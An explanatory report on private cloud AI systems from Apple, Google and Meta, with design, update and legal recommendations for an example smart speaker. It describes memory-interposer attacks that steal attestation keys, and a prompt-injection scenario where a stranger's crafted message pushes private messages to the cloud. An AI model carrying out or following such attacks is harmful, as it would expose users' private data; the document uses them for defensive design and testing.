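The case supports Apple's decision to publish its software because the researcher found the flaw using a virtual PCC server that Apple provides for this purpose. The phone's check could not have caught the flaw, because the faulty program was Apple's own approved software.

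Dittmar and colleagues studied the tokens used by Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). PCC accepted the same one-time token between two and five times. It also did not check that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, or verify the long-lived token's signature, although Apple's published code includes the signature check. These three weaknesses mainly threaten Apple's control over who uses the service. A fourth affects users, because an extra value stored with each one-time token links it to the long-lived token. Only the server that handles a request receives everything needed to make that link, but a compromised server could tell when requests it had read came from the same phone.

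Apple's usage limits worked even though Apple could not identify who sent each request. A long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but as few as 400 consecutive requests a day could disable it for a month or more. The researchers needed over 60 such tokens to send more than 40,000 requests. They saw no sign that earlier requests affected PCC's later answers. This is consistent with deletion but cannot prove it, because a server that stored every request without using it would have given the same answers.

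Dittmar and colleagues reported in slides from June 2026 that Apple had responded by clarifying its documentation but had not changed the protocol or the checks.

The accounting firm EY examined how Apple admits new servers to the fleet. A server must pass five checks, overseen by several people, before it receives a certificate. EY judged Apple's controls effective from July 2024 to July 2025. It did not examine users' devices, the quality of the AI, or the companies that guard some of the buildings. Apple (2026) has published a newer report covering May 2025 to April 2026. Both periods ended before PCC's largest change.

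### The extension to Google Cloud

Until June 2026, every PCC request ran on Apple chips in machines Apple controlled. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* then announced that the most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA graphics chips in Google's data centres.

The new servers rely on confidential computing, the data-centre version of a TEE. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes what each company contributes. Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server, including the software Google uses to manage it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips extend the protection to the model's computation. Google's Titan chip checks the server's start-up sequence. NVIDIA says its system also encrypts data moving between components.

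To guard against a stolen attestation key, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, each with its own key (a root of trust), for any component that could leak user data if compromised. It also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. To forge a server, an attacker would need keys from at least two manufacturers and an entry in the ledger.

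Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved. Google controls the buildings, the machines and the people with physical access to them. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what happens when Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought. An order for stored prompts should produce nothing if the design works. An order to tamper with a running server is more worrying, because the design can only make tampering difficult and hard to target at one person. InfoQ therefore overstates the protection when it describes the system as cryptographic proof that no operator can reach the data.

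Apple promised to publish all the software for these servers, give researchers access to live ones, and update its security guide later in the year. It also said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, recorded an updated guide with a much longer list of topics, including agents and video analysis, but no chapter on Google Cloud. That version was still current at ConductAtlas's last capture on 21 October, five weeks after the release of Siri AI. The software could be in the public log even though the guide has no chapter on it, so an assessor should look there for a Google Cloud release, and ask Apple for research access, before treating the two halves of PCC as equally open to inspection.

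### Physical attacks on data-centre hardware

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the technology that confidential computing depends on. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Memory protected by Intel SGX, and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
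| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An attestation key from Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from an Intel server, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, matters most here because it works on the current type of memory and affects Intel TDX. Processors with TDX encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers could therefore record memory traffic while the processor signed data, recognise repeated values and work out the secret signing key. With the stolen Intel keys, they could also bypass NVIDIA's attestation and run AI work that appeared to be protected but wasn't.

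The attacker needs to open the server and control its operating system. Almost no one can do this except the operator, its staff, and anyone who can compel or bribe them, and these are the people a private cloud is meant to exclude. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products defend against. The operator can, however, patch faults in firmware. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list flaws in Intel TDX firmware from February 2026 and a flaw from April that could have let malicious management software compromise machines protected by AMD.

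Apple says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against attackers with privileged access. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, made the same argument using a four-level scale for cloud AI. Conventional services are at level 0, and only level 3 includes defences against hardware tampering. Apple designed the scale and puts its own system at the top, but the distinction between levels is useful.

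The added layers help most against someone who buys an Intel server, extracts its key and uses it to impersonate a PCC server. The purchased machine would not be in Apple's ledger, and the Intel key would not satisfy the second root of trust. The layers help less if someone fits an interposer to a server already in the fleet. That server would still be running approved software, so both manufacturers' attestations could be accurate, and its ledger entry would confirm that it belongs to the fleet without showing whether anyone had opened it since. The attacker would lack the control of the operating system that TEE.fail needed, because Apple also checks the server's own system software. Beyond that, the user depends on guards, cameras and the difficulty of targeting one person. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution and seals each server with a tamper switch.

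### Google's and Meta's private clouds

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features too demanding for a phone. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, lets WhatsApp users who turn it on get summaries of messages that Meta otherwise cannot read. Both follow the same design as PCC.

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple; Intel, NVIDIA and Google in Google Cloud | Google's AI chips and AMD processors | AMD and NVIDIA |
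| Hiding who asks | Blind-signed tokens and an outside relay | Anonymous tokens and a relay | Anonymous credentials and an outside relay |
| Public record of server software | Yes | Yes | Yes, held by an outside company |
| Data kept between requests | Limited state within a conversation | Encrypted memory planned | None after the session |
| Outside audit | Admission of servers to the fleet | Design of the system | Design and code |

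*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is an assessment of Google's system by the security company NCC Group. The auditors found that timing differences at the relay might reveal a user's identity under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because the traffic of many users would hide the pattern. The auditors concluded that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose the data. That exception is large for a system meant to protect users from its operator, and it is why a public software record matters. Google called the first audit a foundation in its own *Private AI Compute in the cloud* and promised more ways to verify the system independently.

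*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, called Apple's design far better than many existing ones. The company's later pre-launch audit of Meta's Private Processing found faults in the attestation. The server loaded some settings after taking its software fingerprint, and a malicious insider could have used them to add code that the fingerprint did not cover. The attestation also lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker could have reused an old attestation. Meta fixed both faults. An assessor should ask for a list of everything a server reads after taking its fingerprint, because attestation does not cover it.

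Google is giving up part of the original design of Private AI Compute, which erased all context at the end of each task (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*). The system will now remember information across a user's devices, Google DeepMind announced in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). This memory will be stored encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the information, an isolated part of the server will decrypt it, process the request and encrypt the information again.

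This protects the memory while nobody is using it. But during a request, a compromised server could read the user's stored history, whereas a stateless server would have seen only that request. In the example with 10,000 servers, three exposed requests a month could each expose months of context. How much each request decrypts therefore matters as much as who holds the keys. Apple is moving in the same direction more cautiously. Its guide now lists an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests in a conversation.

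### What attestation leaves open

Attestation confirms that a server is running the published model, but not that the model is accurate or that its training left no backdoor. Dittmar and colleagues tested the PCC model of early 2026 on multiple-choice questions and found it less accurate than most competitors. On some questions, its reasoning looped for a median of 22 seconds without producing an answer.

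Attestation doesn't stop prompt injection either, because the approved server still reads any instructions a stranger has put in an email. The summary of Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session with its engineers, treats this as a separate problem, which Apple addresses by limiting what the model may do. The same engineers told developers that PCC's guarantees end when an app sends data to another company's model, even if the app uses the same Apple programming interface for that model and PCC.

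A server also cannot prove that it received only the data it needed. To summarise one email, it needs only that email. If the phone sends the whole thread, or the last ten things the user asked about, the server will apply the same protections to the extra data, and every check will succeed. Only the software on the device can prevent the phone from sending more than the task requires.

Users should therefore be able to see when a request leaves the device, ideally through an indicator like the one for a phone's camera. A doctor or lawyer may have a duty to keep certain text off other people's computers, however well protected those are. An indicator would also help users notice mistakes, such as a request to set a timer being sent to the cloud. Without one, Dittmar and colleagues had to take Apple's software apart to learn which features used the cloud. Apple has since become somewhat more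 open. *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iOS 26 and 27 ask for permission before features send data to Google Cloud. Users can also review a record of past PCC requests on the device. However, permission given months earlier doesn't show users that a particular question has just left their phone, and few people read logs.

### A routing rule for the example speaker

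The example speaker's maker doesn't have to build its own PCC. Google Cloud offers open-source software with which an app can verify a protected server and then send it encrypted prompts. The maker still has to decide which requests to send. Ordinary software on the speaker should apply these rules in order:

1. Keep timers, lights, the door lock and anything containing the PIN on the speaker. If the owner has chosen local-only mode, keep everything there.
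2. Keep any request that needs the owner's messages on the speaker. If the on-device model can't handle it, say so and ask before sending the message.
3. Send other requests to the cloud model if the on-device model can't answer them. Include only the current request and text the owner has just referred to.
4. Send nothing unless the server's attestation is fresh and its software is in the public log. If the check fails, tell the owner that the cloud is unavailable.
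5. Turn on a light whenever a request leaves, and record the time and the text sent where the owner can review them.

The third rule is the easiest to get wrong. Chat software normally sends the recent conversation with every question so that the model can understand follow-ups such as "and tomorrow?". If the owner hears a message from the bank and then asks about train times in Portugal, the software would send the bank's message to the cloud along with the harmless question about trains.

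The size of this leak is easy to estimate. Say the household makes 50 requests a day, 20 of them go to the cloud, and one exchange in ten is private. If the speaker attaches the last four exchanges to each request, the chance that at least one of them is private is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

20 × 0.34 = about 7 requests a day

With the third rule in place, private text leaves the device mainly when the speaker misclassifies a request. Wrongly sending 2% of the five private requests a day would leak one request every ten days. The first figure assumes that private exchanges are spread evenly through the day. In practice they come in clusters, which would lower that figure, but the attached history would still leak far more than these errors would.

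Software that classifies requests by their wording might mistake "What did Dr Meyer say about Thursday?" for a short factual question before searching the user's messages for an answer. The smart speaker should therefore classify the request again after it has gathered the text, based on where that text came from.

A stranger can also influence whether a request goes to the cloud. If the speaker automatically sends whatever its small model can't handle, they can write a message long or confusing enough to make that model fail. The message then goes to the cloud, along with any others the owner asked about. The question in the second rule prevents this, provided that it comes from fixed software rather than from the model that has just read the message.

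Even when the device is right to send a request to the cloud, the relay can see the household's internet address and the time of the request, and the size of the encrypted request hints at its length. Over several weeks, the request times may show when people are at home. Padding requests to a few standard sizes hides most of the difference in length but not the timing. Web searches need separate attention, because the search company is outside the private cloud and receives the query in readable form.

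An assessor can test the rule by putting a different made-up word in each message, calendar entry and earlier exchange, using the speaker normally for a day, and searching everything that reaches a development server for those words. Each word found should match an occasion when the owner agreed to send the text containing it. The assessor should then direct the speaker to a server whose software is not in the log, and then present it with an old attestation from a genuine server. The light should stay off in both cases.

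## Updates, end of support and the owner's right to modify

Any of the checks described so far may turn out to have a flaw after the product goes on sale. How fast the maker can fix it depends on where the flaw is.

A maker can replace a cloud model or its filters on the server, and every customer gets the new version with their next request. A bad change reaches everyone just as quickly, and customers cannot decline it. The maker has to repeat its tests with hostile text whenever it replaces the model.

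A repair to an on-device model or filter works only once each speaker has installed it. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 speakers, of which 3,000 are offline or have automatic updates switched off. Each day, a fifth of the others that still need the update install it:

After 7 days: 97,000 × 0.8⁷ + 3,000 = about 23,300 vulnerable speakers

After 30 days: 97,000 × 0.8³⁰ + 3,000 = about 3,100 vulnerable speakers

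After a month, nearly all the speakers still vulnerable are ones that don't update at all. For those still connected, the cloud service can refuse remote door commands until the owner installs the fix.

A new model is a 1.5 GB download, while a new word list may take a few kilobytes. The maker can still sign the whole package by signing a list of hashes, one for each file. The speaker then downloads only the files that changed and checks all of them against the new list.

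No update can repair a flaw in the boot ROM, so the maker has to plan around it for as long as people use the speaker.

### Blocking old software without trapping the owner

The version counter that blocks old software can disable a speaker if the counter goes up at the wrong moment. A safe update takes four steps:

1. The speaker downloads the new version into a spare part of its storage while the old one keeps running.
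2. It checks the signature and the version number.
3. It restarts from the new copy and returns to the old one if the new one fails.
4. It raises the counter once the new version has run properly.

If the speaker raised the counter before restarting, a faulty update would leave it with a new version that doesn't work and an old one it won't start. Keeping two copies of the model takes 3 GB of storage instead of 1.5 GB.

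The counter can also be a problem for owners when an update repairs a flaw but removes a feature, because they can't go back to the earlier version. The maker can reduce this problem by giving each release a separate security number that goes up only when the release repairs an exploitable flaw.

| Release | Change | Security number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Original features | 3 |
| 5.1 | New voice, no local-only mode | 3 |
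| 5.2 | Repair of a bootloader flaw | 4 |
| 5.3 | New on-device model | 4 |

An owner who dislikes version 5.1 can return to 5.0. Once the speaker has installed 5.2, it accepts only releases signed with number 4 or higher, which excludes the original 5.0. The maker can still restore local-only mode for these owners by adding the repair to 5.0 and signing the result with number 4.

### When the cloud service ends

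The AI Pin, a wearable assistant from the start-up Humane, depended on the cloud for almost everything. In February 2025 Humane gave customers ten days' notice that their pins would stop working. Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days* reported that calls, messages and AI queries would end on 28 February and that Humane would then delete customers' stored data. Humane said that offline "features like battery level, etc." would still work (quoted in Willison, 2025).

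The pin cost $699 at first and later $499. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane’s Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* (2025) gives its lifetime as 15 months, while 404 Media's *The Humane AI Pin* (2025) gives it as about ten months from its release in April 2024. Only people who had bought one in the previous 90 days could get a refund. Consumer Reports estimated that refunding 8,000 pins would cost $5.6 million, less than 5% of the $116 million HP paid for Humane's software and patents. Because HP bought these assets and not the company, it may have avoided Humane's obligations to customers. Consumer Reports argued that HP should pay anyway, since Humane's leaders were joining HP and almost nothing of the company remained.

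Running costs give makers a reason to end a service. At half a cent per request, the example speaker's 20 cloud requests a day add up quickly:

20 × 365 × $0.005 = $36.50 a year

$36.50 × 5 = $182.50 over five years

That is more than many smart speakers cost. Cheaper models may lower the figure, but a maker paid only at the sale loses money on every later request.

A maker can also keep the old service running for devices it leaves out of the new one. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* excludes the first two generations of the Echo and Echo Show, the first Echo Dot and Echo Spot, and several other products, all of which keep the original Alexa. According to Stuff, Amazon says 97% of the devices it has ever shipped can support Alexa+ and puts the total at 600 million. If both figures cover the same devices, about 18 million cannot, though many are probably no longer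 in use.

Alexa+ runs on Amazon's servers, so these products don't need a processor that can run the model. Amazon's list gives no reason for excluding them. Their owners now depend on Amazon to keep maintaining an older service. In July, Android Authority's *Older Amazon Echo speakers are acting up* (2026) reported that some first-generation Echos had become slow or stopped responding. Amazon had not commented, so owners could not tell whether this was a temporary fault.

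After a service closes, speakers may keep contacting the maker's domain for years. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and obtain a valid certificate for it. The speakers would still reject updates without the maker's signature, but they might send the stranger requests and account tokens. The maker should therefore turn off these connections in a final update and keep the domain registered.

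### What can keep working

A local mode helps the most people because owners don't have to do anything. The example speaker can keep running timers and lights without the cloud. A thin client has no local model, but its maker can let owners connect it to their own server.

A final release that unlocks the bootloader gives owners more freedom but requires more skill. Owners also need drivers or documentation for the hardware. Without them, some parts may not work, as with the camera on the unlocked Echo Show 5. The maker should not publish its signing key, because anyone could then use it to sign software, and speakers that are still locked would accept that software as the maker's.

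Some devices are open from the start. Home Assistant's *Bring choice to voice* describes one, the $69 Voice Preview Edition, released in December 2024 with open hardware, firmware and software. Its case can be unscrewed, and its mute switch cuts power to the microphones. With 8 MB of working memory, it detects the wake word itself and leaves the rest of the processing to the owner's Home Assistant computer or a cloud service.

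The local option that needs the least computing power recognises only set phrases, so it can turn on a lamp but cannot add milk to a shopping list. Recognising free speech locally takes a small PC, and a local language model usually needs more powerful hardware. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* gives response times for a model with 4 billion parameters on a high-end graphics card. By default, ordinary software handles each command first and passes on to the language model only those it doesn't recognise, so lights keep working if the owner loses access to the model. Home Assistant calls AI in the home experimental and advises caution about letting it control anything important.

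Open software lets owners replace what a device ships with, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain it. The hardware company Pine64 launched the PineVoice, a $50 open speaker, in June 2026. *Pine64 launch $50 smart speaker for Home Assistant tinkerers* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that the speaker shipped with a 30-day warranty and software for a connection method that its developers had already deprecated.

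### The law in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) is taking effect in stages. Its reporting rules began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Flaws found in good-faith research don't count as exploited, so Apple would not have had to report RSAC's attack on its model. A speaker maker would have to report a boot flaw once it learned that a reseller had used the flaw to bug its speakers.

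The rest applies from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains how the date affects older products:

| When the maker supplied the speaker | Reporting of exploited flaws | Security repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 December 2027 | Required now, even after support has ended | Required only if someone substantially modifies the speaker after that date |
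| From 11 December 2027 | Required | Required for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time |

An update that gives an old speaker a new purpose, such as unlocking doors, might count as a substantial modification. The Commission published guidance on this question in July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

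Makers must support a product for more than five years if people are likely to use it that long. Consumer products should install security updates automatically and let owners switch this off. Where technically feasible, makers should supply security updates separately from new features, which would help owners avoid some unwanted changes that a version counter prevents them from undoing. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Makers may keep a public archive of old versions if they warn users about the risks.

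The Act covers cloud software that the maker designs or commissions, if the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. The maker's own assistant service would qualify, but a general-purpose model that another company developed independently might not.

The support this Act requires is the handling of vulnerabilities. A maker could end its cloud assistant after two years and still comply by repairing flaws in the rest of the product. The European Union also asks makers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the repairs, but doesn't require it. The Act gives owners no right to an unlocked bootloader.

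The UK has had rules for consumer connected products since 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and a date until which they will supply security updates. The rules set no minimum period, so a maker can lawfully offer support for a very short time as long as it tells buyers.

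US law is unclear about how long a maker must support a connected product. Consumer Reports points to a 2016 case in which Nest Labs shut down the servers for a $300 home hub. The Federal Trade Commission took no formal action, partly because the company gave full refunds.

US law is more specific about modification. Section 1201 of the copyright statute generally prohibits people from bypassing a digital lock on copyrighted software. An exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* lets people unlock a voice assistant device to run lawfully obtained apps on it or to remove software. It has several limits:

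- These must be the only purposes. Unlocking a speaker to copy its model's weights would not qualify.
- The device must be designed for a home or office and controlled mainly by voice. A wearable such as the AI Pin would have to qualify under a separate exemption for portable devices.
- The exemption covers the act of unlocking, but no exemption of this kind can lift the ban on supplying unlocking tools. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) states this in a footnote. An owner may therefore be allowed to unlock a speaker with a program that its developer was not allowed to distribute.
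- It is temporary. The Federal Register (2024) gives it three years from 28 October 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the head of the office intends to recommend renewing it until October 2030, but the Librarian of Congress makes the decision.

Separate exemptions cover consumer device repair and good-faith security research. None of them requires a manufacturer to help, or prevents it from patching the flaw that an owner used.

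### Why the case for a lock weakens with age

Makers have good reasons to lock a speaker so that it accepts only approved software. A thief gains less from a locked speaker that the cloud service will not activate. The lock also helps protect later buyers and the rest of the household from hidden software changes.

Owners want to unlock speakers to repair them, to control where their voice data goes, and to avoid throwing away working hardware. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the first US exemption for voice assistants in 2018. It argues that section 1201 gives makers too much control over products that other people own.

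While the maker supplies repairs, the lock keeps the speaker running tested software. Once support ends, known flaws remain because the lock stops anyone else from installing a repair. It should therefore be possible to unlock an old speaker, but hard to do so secretly, because the risk of a hidden back door remains.

Google's Pixel phones show that this can work. Unlocking the bootloader erases the user's data, and the phone displays a warning every time it starts. The owner can then install another system and lock the phone again with that system's key.

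### A policy for the example speaker

The maker should support the speaker for at least five years after shipping the last unit, and publish the month and year in which support will end. Counting from the launch date would give less protection to people who buy late. The maker should also promise a year's notice before closing the cloud service and let owners download their data during that year.

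Owners should be able to request an unlock from the day they buy the speaker:

1. The account holder requests it in the phone app. The server refuses if someone has reported the speaker stolen. Otherwise, the speaker announces the request aloud every day for a week, so that the rest of the household knows.
2. The server cancels the speaker's credentials and its permission to open the door.
3. The speaker erases its messages, tokens and service keys, along with any private weights, and only then unlocks. If the power fails, it resumes erasing at the next start.
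4. The first part of the bootloader stays locked. It gives a spoken warning and turns on an amber light before it starts the owner's software.

To reverse the unlock, the owner installs the maker's signed software, which erases the speaker again. Once the speaker passes attestation, the server issues it new credentials. The maker should test both unlocking and relocking on retail units, because Rabbit's official unlock never took effect on Belshaw's R1.

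A skilled reseller can suppress the warning by using the boot ROM flaw instead of the official unlock. The official unlock still helps, because honest owners no longer need to develop and share an exploit that resellers could also use.

The maker should also prepare a final software release before the first sale, because a failing company may not have the time or staff to write one. An independent organisation should hold this release and publish it if the company closes. The release keeps timers, lights and short questions, but stops contacting the maker's servers. It removes web lookups, message reading and door control, because nobody will be fixing flaws that malicious text could exploit. The owner can then unlock the speaker by holding down a button, without a server's permission. A thief could also do this, but unlocking erases the data on the speaker.

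Each time the maker raises the security number, it has to update the deposited final release, sign it with the new number and test it again. Otherwise, speakers with the latest fixes would reject it as out of date.
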